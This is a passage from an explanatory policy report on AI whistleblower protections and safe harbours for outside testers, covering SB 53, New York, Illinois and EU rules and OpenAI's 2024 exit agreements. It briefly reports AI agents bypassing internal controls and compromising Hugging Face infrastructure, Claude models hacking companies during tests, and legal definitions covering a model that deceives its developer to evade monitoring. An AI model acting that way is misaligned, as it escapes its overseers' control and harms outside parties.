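# Whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators as sources of information about AI developers

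## What AI developers disclose, and what employees and outside testers can add

Two kinds of legal protection cover people who learn something about an AI model that its developer has not made public. Whistleblower protections stop an employer from punishing staff who report danger or lawbreaking, and safe harbours stop a developer from suing outside evaluators, or closing their accounts, for testing its models in good faith. The case for both starts with the fact that most of what governments and the public know about the most advanced models comes from the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

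Until recently, AI developers decided almost alone how much to reveal. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, rated 14 major developers on reports they had submitted themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives their average scores for openness as 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks, and 15% on the models' effects once in use. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made part of this disclosure compulsory.

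### The duties in four jurisdictions

The three state laws share two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

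California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that the company runs only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within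 30 days.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report covers little more than basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card, the document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

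Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Normally every three months, large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

New York and Illinois copied this template and tightened parts of it. New York's RAISE Act cuts the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sends the reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline and adds a requirement for a yearly independent audit.

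The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail, and regulators presume that companies following it comply with the Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their framework and, before putting a model on the market, a Model Report on its risks and the measures against them. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure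 and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | none |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 or 5 days for the types above |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
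| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |

So at the start of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. But in Europe, providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), points out.

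### Where the documents fall short

None of the state laws requires a company to run any particular test. Under SB 53, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. The developer sets its own danger thresholds, chooses its own assessments and summarises the results of those its framework called for, so the summaries leave out any problem it never looked for. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes and justifies any redactions as far as those concerns allow.

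The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This constrains outright lying, but a summary can omit an awkward result without containing a false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue, and will struggle to show that the omission was misleading unless somebody who saw the result comes forward.

Other information never reaches the public. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no public report, and the quarterly summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law because, according to the legislature, disclosing them could threaten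 public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public will get an anonymised annual digest of incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. In Europe, confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. Signatories publish summarised frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary", according to a list of the Code's commitments on LexBlog.

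The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. In California, loss of control over a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Much alarming behaviour fits neither description. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The public learned of both from the developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete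 harm.

A company can also comply with SB 53 by publishing very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives xAI as an example. Its founder, Elon Musk, often speaks about the existential risk from superintelligent AI, yet xAI complies by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", which describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail that its competitors typically provide. He still thinks the act's light touch is good on the whole, and treats thin compliance as its downside.

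The penalty clause also encourages vague frameworks. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, and general commitments are harder to break than specific ones. New York's office can write rules and might use them to demand more, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could police Californian software companies with much precision. Europe's standards are higher on paper. Signatories of the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework with justified criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can now demand documents and access to models. But much of that scrutiny stays between the company and the Office.

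### Who else knows something

Employees see information that never leaves the company. They work with models that are still in training or in internal use, attend the meetings where someone decides that a test result is good enough, and know which evaluations the team ran but left out of the system card. A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it inside the organisation, to an authority or to the public. Retaliation is any harm that person suffers because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or company shares, or a lawsuit.

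Employees can reveal only what the company has found out. If nobody there has tested how a model answers questions in a particular language, or what it does after a hundred turns of conversation, there is no result to report. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about official disclosure, whose value is limited by the information developers have. They add that the technology is so new that developers on their own do not understand the risks well enough.

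A third-party evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Some work under contract. Independent researchers have no contract with the developer and usually work through an ordinary customer account. Bommasani and colleagues use the term more strictly, calling contractors "second-party" and keeping "third-party" for people with no commercial tie to the developer. They credit this last group with three strengths: thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs to do so; they come from places, professions and social groups that are mostly missing from developers' own staff, so they notice different failures; and they have no stake in selling the model.

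Outsiders can also compare companies, which an employee of one company mostly cannot. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, often works on several developers' models, so a flaw found in one may also exist in the others. But outsiders see only the released product, and an employee is more likely than they are to know whether the developer was already aware of a dangerous behaviour.

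Companies' terms of service often prohibit the kind of testing that would turn up such flaws, and this is the problem that a safe harbour addresses. A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within stated conditions will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbour is a promise or rule that such testing will not cost the tester their account, or at least that someone independent will review a suspension. A researcher may well need both, since immunity from a lawsuit is of little use to someone who can no longer log in. (Lawyers use the same phrase for something unrelated. In Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) the "safe-harbor provision" is a rule that lets developers comply with the state act by meeting an equivalent federal standard.)

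### The California Report's argument

The California Report is the best-known statement of the idea that whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators belong together as tools of transparency. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their working group published the report in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

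Its approach is "trust but verify". Developers understand their models better than anyone, so policy should begin by getting them to publish what they know. Publication alone does not make a company accountable, because readers cannot check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also want independent validation, reinforced by protections for whistleblowers and researchers. On this view, these protections are mainly ways to obtain information "above and beyond" what developers release, rather than matters of fairness to employees or academic freedom.

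The support for this is mostly historical. Energy companies did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about the climate effects of their products, and the working group argues that outside risk assessment could have supplied the missing evidence. This example shows why a government should not rely on an industry's own account, but it is weaker evidence that these particular protections would have revealed what the companies did not share. The group concedes that the effects of transparency are hard to measure because they are "diffuse and indirect". It also deliberately does not address how to enforce whistleblower law or how that law should interact with non-disclosure agreements, though it calls both essential to the design.

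Legislators then adopted only the whistleblower half of the proposal. The report's sixth principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. SB 53's findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. The bill's text in AGORA has a full chapter protecting certain employees but no safe harbour for independent researchers. Illinois also protected employees without creating a safe harbour. New York's law, however, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

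### Three ways protection can add information

The most obvious way for employees and outside testers to add to what developers disclose is to report new facts directly. An employee might tell the Attorney General that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, or a researcher might publish a flaw that the system card does not mention. But employees' reports under California's act are exempt from public-records requests, as are incident reports, so what an employee reports may reach only the state.

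Protection can also deter companies from making false statements. The people who draft a system card know that colleagues ran the tests behind it. If those colleagues can safely report a false figure, and outsiders can lawfully rerun the test on the released model, publishing a false figure becomes riskier. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, so deterrence depends mostly on the fear of exposure. Successful deterrence makes system cards more accurate, but it may not produce any reports to count. It works much less well against vagueness, because a framework like xAI's contains few statements that an employee could show to be false.

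Finally, protections make silence more informative. If staff expect to lose their jobs and shares for speaking up, outsiders can learn almost nothing from their silence. If staff can speak safely and usually report the dangers they see, their silence is some evidence that they have seen none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone who saw a problem would have been to report it, which one can at least try to estimate. Similarly, the absence of published flaws in a model is more reassuring if researchers were free to look for them.

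Unlike the other two, this can falsely reassure outsiders. If a protection looks strong on paper but employees do not trust it, they may stay silent out of fear, and outsiders may take their silence as a good sign. In California, the public cannot yet tell whether employees have reported anything. Until the Attorney General publishes the first anonymised summary of employee reports, a year with no reports would look the same from outside as a year with twenty. The duty to publish these summaries begins on 1 January 2027.

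## Finding what keeps employees silent

Anyone drafting a law against retaliation should first find out what keeps employees silent, because the protection has to fit what they fear. A remedy for dismissal helps an engineer who is afraid of being fired, but not a colleague who has already resigned and could lose shares worth several years' pay. The best evidence of what keeps employees of AI developers silent comes from OpenAI in 2024.

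### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's contract for departing employees contained a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the company's confidential information secret. The contract also had a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. The clause applied even to criticism based on public facts, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed was a violation, according to the Vox passage in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

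People signed because of their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's termination papers required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. The blogger Hasnain quotes this requirement from the Vox report, along with an admission by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that the provision dated from 2019.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, and when he wrote about his refusal on an online forum, he believed he had lost it.

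After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Days later Vox obtained documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the terms, as Gizmodo reported. His signature makes his denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. That OpenAI never used the power is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company does not have to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

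OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity, released former staff from the non-disparagement terms and removed those terms from its exit paperwork. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expressed doubt that every former employee had received the release, and noted that anyone still under the contract could not say so. OpenAI later stated that it had voided the terms for all current and former employees.

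Publicity achieved all this without any change in the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any other frontier developer could still propose similar terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

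- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
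- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Where an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until it does, they should be free to go public.

Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The company had already dropped its non-disparagement terms, so those terms cannot have been their only worry. The signatories mentioned a fear of "various forms of retaliation", given the industry's history.

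Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, remarked that people who accused OpenAI of recklessness were offering few details. Readers of the letter could not tell whether these people had few details to offer or had more that they could not safely publish. OpenAI had withdrawn only its ban on criticism, and the duty to keep confidential information secret remained.

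### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, about the wording of OpenAI's contracts. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to keep the agreements secret and give up government rewards for useful tips.

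They asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI and make it hand over every employment, severance or investor agreement containing an NDA, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. They believed OpenAI's corrections did not settle the matter. The SEC had sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 over a similar clause, even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

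Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for years, took up the complaint. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted those requests. A high number would have suggested that staff thought they needed the company's consent to report concerns about it.

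OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any national, state or local agency. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), reprinted from the Washington Post, reports this reply and Altman's statement that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the agreements they requested in July.

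According to *Grassley to Zuckerberg*, former Meta employee Sarah Wynn-Williams later alleged that her severance agreement broke the same SEC rule OpenAI had been accused of violating.

### What an employee stands to lose

An NDA can silence people even if no court would enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from four agencies and specialists from six organisations that deal with whistleblowing. Most of the specialists said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements deter reports, and explained that employees often do not realise a court would probably refuse to enforce a very broad one. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) also records that the cost of legal advice, including advice on what the NDA means, puts people off. These opinions from practitioners in many industries make the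 effect credible but do not show how many reports it prevents.

Equity gives AI companies unusual power over their staff. It makes up a large part of pay at many leading developers, and employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. They often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and controls. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives the company leverage even over people whose shares it never threatens to cancel, because it can decide who may sell and ask them to sign an agreement first.

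At-will employment adds to this. Most private-sector employers in the United States can dismiss someone at any time, for almost any reason or none, so a company that wants to punish a report can usually find another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues describe the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, and those colleagues may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if OpenAI's account is true.

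A court case might settle such a question in public. But many employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually in a closed hearing. An employee deciding whether to report a danger then cannot look up what happened to the last person who did. California tried to stop employers from making a job conditional on giving up the right to sue. But an injunction bars its Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. A state that wants to stop employers from requiring arbitration may therefore need Congress to act.

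Employees from abroad may have more to lose, since dismissal can end the right to stay in the country for those whose visas depend on the job. California treats it as retaliation if an employer reports a worker's suspected immigration status, or threatens to, because the worker exercised a legal right. But workers on these visas can have reason to keep quiet even if their employer does neither. It is hard to estimate how many people at AI developers stay silent for this reason, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect of contracts and equity.

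Employees may also stay silent because they worry about finding another job. Few companies train frontier models, and a researcher they all regard as disloyal may have to leave the field. One of GAO's specialists said that some whistleblowers expect some retaliation at work, and that they may also fear blacklisting, which is a greater harm. California forbids employers to punish employees for whistleblowing in an earlier job. This helps people once another company has hired them, but an applicant who never receives a reply will struggle to prove why.

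A law that only forbade dismissal would not have helped Kokotajlo, who had already left his job. The current employees who signed anonymously had jobs and careers to protect as well as shares, and they still withheld their names after the non-disparagement terms ended.

### What general law already covered

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important protection that people at frontier developers had before any AI-specific statute, because most of these companies have their headquarters in the state. Under this section, employers may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of any federal or state statute, or of any federal, state or local regulation. They also may not punish someone for refusing to take part in something illegal, or because they believe the person might report a violation, and they may not adopt a policy that prevents such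 reports.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a California appeal court has held that this covers people who turn out to be wrong about the law. The statute protects reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the press or the kind of independent safety organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories had in mind.

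The section also has an exception that matters to AI companies. It does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information", according to the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that the exception was still there in January 2025. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Read literally, the two laws could protect an employee from being sued for handing over a secret test result but leave them without section 1102.5's protection against dismissal.

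Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry, with separate statutes for workers in railways and food processing, for example. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 such laws, none of them written for AI. An employee might report a false public claim about a model's safety to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC can keep the report confidential, but it has no power to protect the employee from retaliation. In California, section 1102.5 could provide that protection if the employee reasonably believed that the claim was illegal.

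Where no statute applies, a judge may still find that a dismissal violated "public policy". States differ widely on what this means, and LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict the result, so this protection is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a career.

Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule at the centre of the OpenAI complaint, prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Imposing a restrictive agreement can break the rule even if the agreement hasn't silenced anyone. The SEC brought 11 cases over efforts to impede reports in the 2024 financial year, the most since its whistleblower programme began in 2011, and one case has ended in a penalty of $18 million. However, the rule helps someone worried about a dangerous model only if the danger also involves a securities violation, for example because the company misled its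 investors. The agency cannot give anyone their job back. Its rewards for tips have also become harder to win, since it denied more than 85% of claims last year, according to GIR (2026), a legal news service.

### Dangers that break no law

Nearly all of these protections apply only to reports of a suspected violation of law. The "Right to Warn" signatories thought this made the protections inadequate, because many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

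According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet its May 2024 launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Post judged that the rush undermined a safety pledge that OpenAI had made to the White House in July 2023. That pledge was voluntary, so an employee who reported that the company had broken it would not, for that reason alone, have been reporting a violation of any statute or regulation.

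Bullock and Arnold imagine a more serious case. A routine evaluation finds that a new model, with a little jailbreaking, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases it with safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports the real results to the government confidentially, and the company fires them. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have legal recourse under the law as of June 2025, because it is uncertain whether the company broke the law.

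Their example of a company that lies about its safety tests makes the gap look wider than it is in one respect. Such a company may well be deceiving customers or investors, and section 1102.5 requires only that the employee have reasonable cause to think so. LawAI's example involves no lie. Tests show that a model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government about it. The protection is therefore weakest where a company knows of a serious danger and makes no false statement about it.

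The gap has since narrowed in California. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that a company might not break any law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach violates state law, and section 1102.5 should protect employees who report it. SB 53 also has its own protection for some reports of catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 still adds little protection if a framework is as vague as xAI's or omits the danger an employee has found.

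### The case for relying on general law

There is a reasonable argument that general law is enough. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of any kind of law, even if the employee is honestly mistaken. Bullock and Arnold concede that American criminal law contains very broad offences, which a prosecutor might stretch to fit reckless conduct after a disaster. An employee could therefore often find some law that the company may have broken. OpenAI also withdrew the worst terms of its contracts within weeks of their becoming public, without any new statute.

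This underestimates the uncertainty an employee faces before a disaster. They would have to work out which offence a prosecutor might one day allege, decide whether their belief that it had occurred was reasonable, and risk their job and shares on the answer. Some will hire a lawyer, and others will say nothing. The correction at OpenAI happened because one person was willing to lose a fortune, and other employees cannot be relied on to do the same.

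The objection from trade secrets is stronger. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire an employee and obtain model weights or research methods without penalty. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report and how much it may reveal, but much weaker reasons to deny protection for a confidential report to a government office. Federal law already allows employees to disclose trade secrets in such a report when they suspect a crime. The office is no more likely to leak an evaluation result to a competitor when the result reveals a danger that breaks no law.

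Companies can also argue that they need candid internal debate. People speak more freely in a safety meeting if they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper. If any doubt might become a report, managers may invite fewer doubters and teams may write less down, so the company may know less about its own models. This objection counts most against the signatories' request for freedom to publish. Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information that could help another organisation replicate a system. He places internal discussions outside that definition, so a promise that protected only trade secrets would leave them open to publication.

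Confidential reports to an agency carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Californian employers already accept that risk whenever an employee suspects them of breaking the law. Candour inside a company also does not always change what the company does. According to the Post, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the GPT-4o timetable, and the company's leaders went ahead.

Defenders of general law are right that the remedy need not be a statute about AI. Illinois already protects any employee, in any industry, who in good faith discloses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California, where most of the people who build frontier models work, has no equivalent in its general law.

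## Deciding who is protected and what they may report

California's legislators filled part of that gap in 2025, but only for certain employees and only for the largest dangers. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide who may report and what they may report. If either rule is too narrow, the law can achieve little however broad the other is, because almost no danger qualifies or because the person who notices one works for a contractor and isn't covered.

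### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53 kept section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and added a second tier of protection. Since January 2026, any employee may also report violations of SB 53 itself under the older section. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives examples of what staff can report: a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, a missing transparency report, a breach of the company's own framework, or a critical safety incident that the company kept from the state. LawAI considers this the act's major success.

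The second tier of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers dangers that may not involve a violation of law. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

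A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
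- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another company's foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

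LawAI points out that, under the single-incident rule, a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. If a model gave doctors wrong doses and killed 300 patients across 200 hospitals, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident, and they would not fit any of the three kinds of incident either. LawAI also reads the second item on the list as excluding any cyberattack that a human tells the model to carry out, however large.

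A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them out of the company, with harmful results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

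SB 53 contains two versions of this definition. The version that governs companies' incident reports counts interference with the weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the version in the whistleblower chapter also counts interference that results in property damage or loss. The whistleblower chapter also refers to foundation models in general, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its models even if training it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

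The difference over property affects who counts as a covered employee. A company's model weights are its property, and LawAI argues that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of losing them. Under this reading, a substantial share of a developer's staff could be covered. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects a court may have to decide.

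The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine who is a covered employee, but it does not limit what that employee may report. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, treats the four incidents in the definition as the list of reportable subjects, and concludes in its comparison of whistleblower laws that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs. The statute does not support this conclusion, because a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable. The mistake is understandable, since the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, gave only a tentative answer when the Public Press asked whether it protected people who report before harm occurs: "I think it would be before or after."

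### How certain an employee must be

Whistleblower laws also differ in what they require of an employee's belief, though none of the standards discussed here requires it to be correct. SB 53's standard, "reasonable cause to believe", and New York's, "reasonably believes", both require the belief to make sense given what the employee knew. A "good faith" standard is easier to meet because the employee only has to hold the belief honestly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* changed the state's general whistleblower law from reasonable cause to good faith at the start of 2025.

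Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that a company could therefore identify and punish an employee who used the channel to report a sincere but poorly founded worry, and the employee would have no claim under the new chapter. A drafter can avoid this by using the same standard for the channel and for protection.

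### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected much the same people for reporting any risk of serious harm. The California Report also favoured wide coverage, arguing that protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees would bring "stronger accountability benefits".

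The Public Press reports that legislators narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. They limited the new protection to employees in safety roles, restricted the dangers those employees could report, and added the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, also dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September.

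Nobody has fully explained who asked for this. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who took part. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from organisations to other committees, including strong objections from opponents to the early whistleblower provisions, but it disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic, which later publicly supported the bill, had given "technical assistance".

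The most direct explanation comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. If the law protected too many people, he argued, many more might use it unfairly against the companies. He described the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

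Some early supporters disagreed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition of who qualifies "concerning" and argued that the broadest scope always best protects both whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said a whistleblower would now need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause, not proof. But employees who haven't consulted a lawyer may well understand the law as she does and keep quiet.

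Wiener called the protection for reporting lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step" and the first of its kind that he knew of, but the Public Press found older and broader examples. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, whether or not anyone has broken a law. California's health-care law also protects patients who report suspected unsafe care.

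### Six laws and proposals compared

Because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, AI employees in New York rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The two remaining rows in the table are US federal proposals: Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

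| Law or proposal | Status | Who may report | What they may report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | In force; SB 53 since 1 January 2026 | Employees; safety staff only for dangers that break no law | Violations of law; for safety staff, also dangers from catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause |
| Illinois: SB 315 and the general Whistleblower Act | SB 315 starts 1 January 2027; general act in its current form since 1 January 2025 | All employees and some contractors under the general act; safety staff under SB 315's own section | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Good faith (general act); reasonable cause (SB 315's section) |
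| New York: Labor Law section 740 | In force in its current form since 26 January 2022 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief |
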